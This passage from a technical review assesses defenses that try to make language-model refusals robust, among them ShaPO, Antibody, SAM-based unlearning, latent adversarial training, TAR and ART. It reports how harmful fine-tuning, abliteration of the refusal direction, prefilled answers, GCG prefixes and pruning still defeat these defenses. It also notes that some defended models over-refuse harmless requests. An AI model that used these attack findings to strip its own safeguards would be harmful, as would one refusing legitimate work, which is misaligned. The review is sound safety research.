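The flatter versions did better, but they were also trained differently. The base model had no safety training, and Dr.DPO changes the DPO loss to handle unreliable preference labels. Most of the improvement came before ShaPO's flattening step.

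Higher confidence in the preferred responses could produce the same pattern. If the preference margin changes linearly with the weights, the curvature of the DPO loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p = σ(preference margin). This factor falls from 0.25 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, to 0.062 at a margin of 2.65. Raising the margin that far would by itself cut the curvature by a factor of four, as much as the whole drop in the table. The paper reports that ShaPO's margins grew more than the other methods' margins.

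An ablation on the same model is a cleaner test because it keeps the DPO loss fixed and changes only which neurons the uphill step moves. Two automated judges, MD-Judge and a safety model from NVIDIA, measured attack success on prompts like those in training and on prompts from four other collections.

| Neurons moved | Familiar prompts, MD-Judge | Familiar prompts, NVIDIA | Other prompts, MD-Judge | Other prompts, NVIDIA |
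|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-critical | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Flattening the safety-critical neurons lowered attack success on unfamiliar prompts by 2.5 points under one judge and 2.8 under the other. On familiar prompts, attack success fell under only one of the judges. Flattening everything produced most of the same gain, so the evidence that selecting neurons helps is even weaker. The paper gives no error ranges for these figures. It also doesn't report the eigenvalues or margins of the ablated models, so even this small gain might come from larger margins rather than flatness.

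The headline results show a much larger improvement, but most of it appears to come from Dr.DPO rather than flatness. Averaged over the four unfamiliar collections and both judges, attack success on Llama-3-8B was 22.9% with DPO, 2.1% with Dr.DPO and 1.4% with ShaPO. The headline version of ShaPO evidently builds on Dr.DPO, since adding flatness to plain DPO left attack success far above 1.4%. A second version of ShaPO also learns from a separate reward model. With plain DPO, the reward model cut attack success as measured by MD-Judge from 28.8% to 17.3%, and adding flatness reduced it only slightly more, to 16.0%.

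These tests used prompts from fixed collections, not attacks optimized against the trained model, so the results do not show how ShaPO would fare against GCG or PAIR. The paper also did not test the models after fine-tuning, although its safe distance is about changes to the weights. It did not measure general ability or how often the models refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

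### Flattening the loss on harmful answers

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, flatten a different loss and do test it with fine-tuning. Their method is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. Before the customer's data arrives, the company trains the model to refuse while also reducing

sharpness = (loss on harmful answers now) − (lowest such loss within distance ρ)

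This measures how much easier a harmful answer could become after a small weight change. The method estimates the second term with one downhill step of length ρ. If the slope has length s and the curvature along that step is c, the sharpness is approximately

ρs − ½ρ²c

Reducing it mainly makes the slope smaller. A higher curvature c would also reduce it, because the loss would level off sooner as the weights moved downhill. So "flat" here means a gentle slope, and the method does not specifically train for low curvature.

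The main test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest math problems. Adding the sharpness term alone cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0% and raised math accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%. The complete method cut harmful answers to 1.2%, but it also gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated attack. Its protection weakened when the learning rate reached ten times the default.

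This is better evidence than the ShaPO comparison because the ablation changes only one component and the attack changes the model's weights. The attack was fairly mild, though. If the sharpness term has a constant weight, the method reduces to an earlier defense called Booster, which *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested much more aggressively.

For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and whether its answer was specific and convincing.

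The weaker attack used at most 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defense tested. Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with default settings and by 8 points after tuning. A gentler slope on harmful answers can evidently delay the loss of refusals, but an attacker who can keep training still overcomes the defense.

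### SAM and relearning

Results for unlearning are similar. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, to forget hazardous biology. Their basic unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that treats the material to be forgotten as rejected answers and has no preferred ones. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few of the forgotten texts.

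In the SAM version, the uphill move is in the direction that most undoes the forgetting. Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways to smooth the loss. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, and on the general MMLU exam.

| Training | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | MMLU |
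|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| With random weight noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| With a slope penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% | 45% |

SAM slowed relearning. After one pass over 20 texts, the SAM model had recovered 4 points and the NPO model 17, but with 60 texts the SAM model was back to 55%. The benefit also depended on the unlearning method. RMU, which kept MMLU accuracy at 57%, gained little from SAM. After one pass over 20 texts, its accuracy on the hazardous questions was 58% with SAM and 61% without.

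The improvement is hard to attribute to curvature in particular. The explicit curvature penalty increased resistance to relearning less than SAM did in every test, and less than weight averaging did in the mildest one. Fan and colleagues show plots in which the loss looks smoother after SAM, but they do not report Hessian eigenvalues.

Their mathematical argument for lower curvature also has a gap. They approximate SAM as minimizing L + ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the forgetting loss L, and conclude that training drives Hv to zero, with v the direction of g. But where training on this combined objective settles, g = −ρHv, so Hv can stay well away from zero as long as g is nonzero.

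Fan and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial prefixes from an improved version of GCG. Plain NPO lost much of its unlearning effect, while the versions with SAM and random noise lost none. They take this as evidence that smoothing the loss with respect to the weights also protects against altered prompts.

The sample answers suggest that the SAM model may resist prompt attacks only because it can no longer discuss biology. In one, it answered a biology question with "n n n n n", which counted as successful unlearning, but it gave the same answer without the adversarial prefix. The printed examples also use the same prefix for every model, so the attack may not have been tailored to the SAM version.

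### Training against changes to activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the weights to the activations. For each harmful prompt, the training algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model comply, then updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway:

minimize over weights: largest loss at h + δ, where δ has length at most ε

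This is SAM's objective with the activations h in place of the weights. For small ε, it approximately adds ε times the slope of the loss in activation space to the loss itself, so training on it makes the refusal loss less steep.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested the method with prompts. Without it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 8.6% of harmful requests when asked plainly, 19.7% under GCG, and 48.8% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. Combining refusal training with perturbations to both embeddings and activations gave the best average protection across five attacks. The paper reports that side effects were minimal and that the resulting models were relatively hard to jailbreak by hand.

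Here, training against perturbed activations did help against attacks made through the prompt. That is plausible, because a prompt can only affect the answer by changing the activations. But the result doesn't show that lower sharpness was responsible, since training a model to refuse when its activations are perturbed probably also increases its refusal margin without any perturbation.

LAT did not protect well against harmful outputs when Hossain and colleagues changed the weights. They tested 21 open models, including a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with LAT, and at least one attack on each model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The same Llama model without any added defense reached 0.88.

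### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, aims to keep a model safe even after harmful fine-tuning. In each round of training, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, run a short harmful fine-tuning attack, measure how unsafe the attacked model has become, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. A second loss keeps the model's answers and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

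SAM uses a single short step in the steepest direction, while TAR simulates several steps of an attack. TAR could therefore make the model safer along the simulated paths without flattening the loss in other directions. This would help against attacks that follow similar paths but could leave the model vulnerable to others.

In the original tests, Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on their biosecurity model, usually with 500 steps, and it withstood many that had defeated earlier defenses. They acknowledged that it was less reliable against methods that train only a small part of the model, such as LoRA, and against learning rates unlike those rehearsed in training. They left prompt attacks to future work.

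Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that evaluations of such defenses "can easily mislead audiences" about how durable the defenses are. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred.

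In their own tests, the released TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Formatting errors accounted for 8 points of that gap, and wrong answers for the rest. Because the harmfulness score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, a less capable model can get a lower score without refusing more often. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

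### Does protection carry over from one space to another?

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR with two attacks it was not designed to stop. One supplies the start of a compliant answer and changes only the input. The other, abliteration, finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it, without fine-tuning.

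TAR did not consistently protect against the supplied opening. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered attack success from 20% to 9% on one collection of harmful prompts, but raised it from 10% to 13% on a second and from 11% to 27% on a third. On the third collection, the TAR model also complied with 29% of plain requests, compared with 7% for the original model.

Kuo and colleagues also built a defense called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training, the way TAR simulates fine-tuning. The table shows attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

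| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each defense worked best against the attack it was trained to resist. ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning and abliteration both change the weights. TAR helped somewhat against abliteration, but how much is uncertain. In another experiment on the same prompt collection, TAR cut abliteration's success rate from 85% to 26%. Those figures count a prompt as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it, so they are closer to a worst case than to the success rate of a single attempt.

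ART may also protect against attacks through the input. On a small Gemma model, it reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the response from 20% to 5%. But it also reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to zero and raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%, so the model may simply have become more likely to refuse requests in general.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) makes the broadest claim of transfer. Its method changes how many neurons refusals depend on. It finds safety-critical neurons by comparing the model's activations on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, then gradually switches those neurons off, strongest first, while DPO trains the rest of the model to keep refusing.

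Methods that spread refusals over many directions do not train for flatness, but they could reduce the worst-case curvature. Given the same margin and zero slope, spreading the same total curvature evenly over 100 directions instead of one would make the shortest step that breaks the refusal ten times as long. A test based on random noise, such as VISAGE, might not detect the difference.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that their method made four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba more resistant to pruning, removal of the refusal direction and many prompt attacks, while leaving general abilities largely intact. Pruning had little success even when it removed three times as many neurons as had broken the original models. We would expect resistance to carry over between attacks in this way if they exploited a shared structural weakness. However, the method also gives the models more safety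 training, which could have raised their refusal margins. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks. ART failed against fine-tuning, so their method may not resist it either.

### What does the protection cost?

These methods vary widely in how much they degrade a model's general performance. TAR degrades it the most, and one faulty set of released weights explains only part of the problem. The TAR model that Kuo and colleagues trained scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original model, and refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1%. Che and colleagues found that TAR often left models unable to write fluently.

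Such losses make the safety results hard to interpret, because a damaged model can look robust. Limiting how much ability an attack may destroy does not account for ability the defense has already destroyed. Researchers could compare each defended model with an undefended one that performs equally well on ordinary tasks. If the weaker undefended model also gave fewer useful harmful answers, the defense would deserve less credit.

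SAM does less harm to MMLU accuracy. Adding it to NPO lowered accuracy by 2 points, and adding it to gradient difference, another unlearning method, raised accuracy by 3 points. Most of the loss with NPO and SAM combined came from NPO itself, which left accuracy at 44%, compared with 57% for RMU.

ShaPO's only known drawback is that it takes more computing time. Training Llama-3-8B took 89 minutes with ShaPO and 46 with DPO. ShaPO uses the shifted weights at only one step in five, but training probably takes nearly twice as long because the published algorithm computes the shift at every step.
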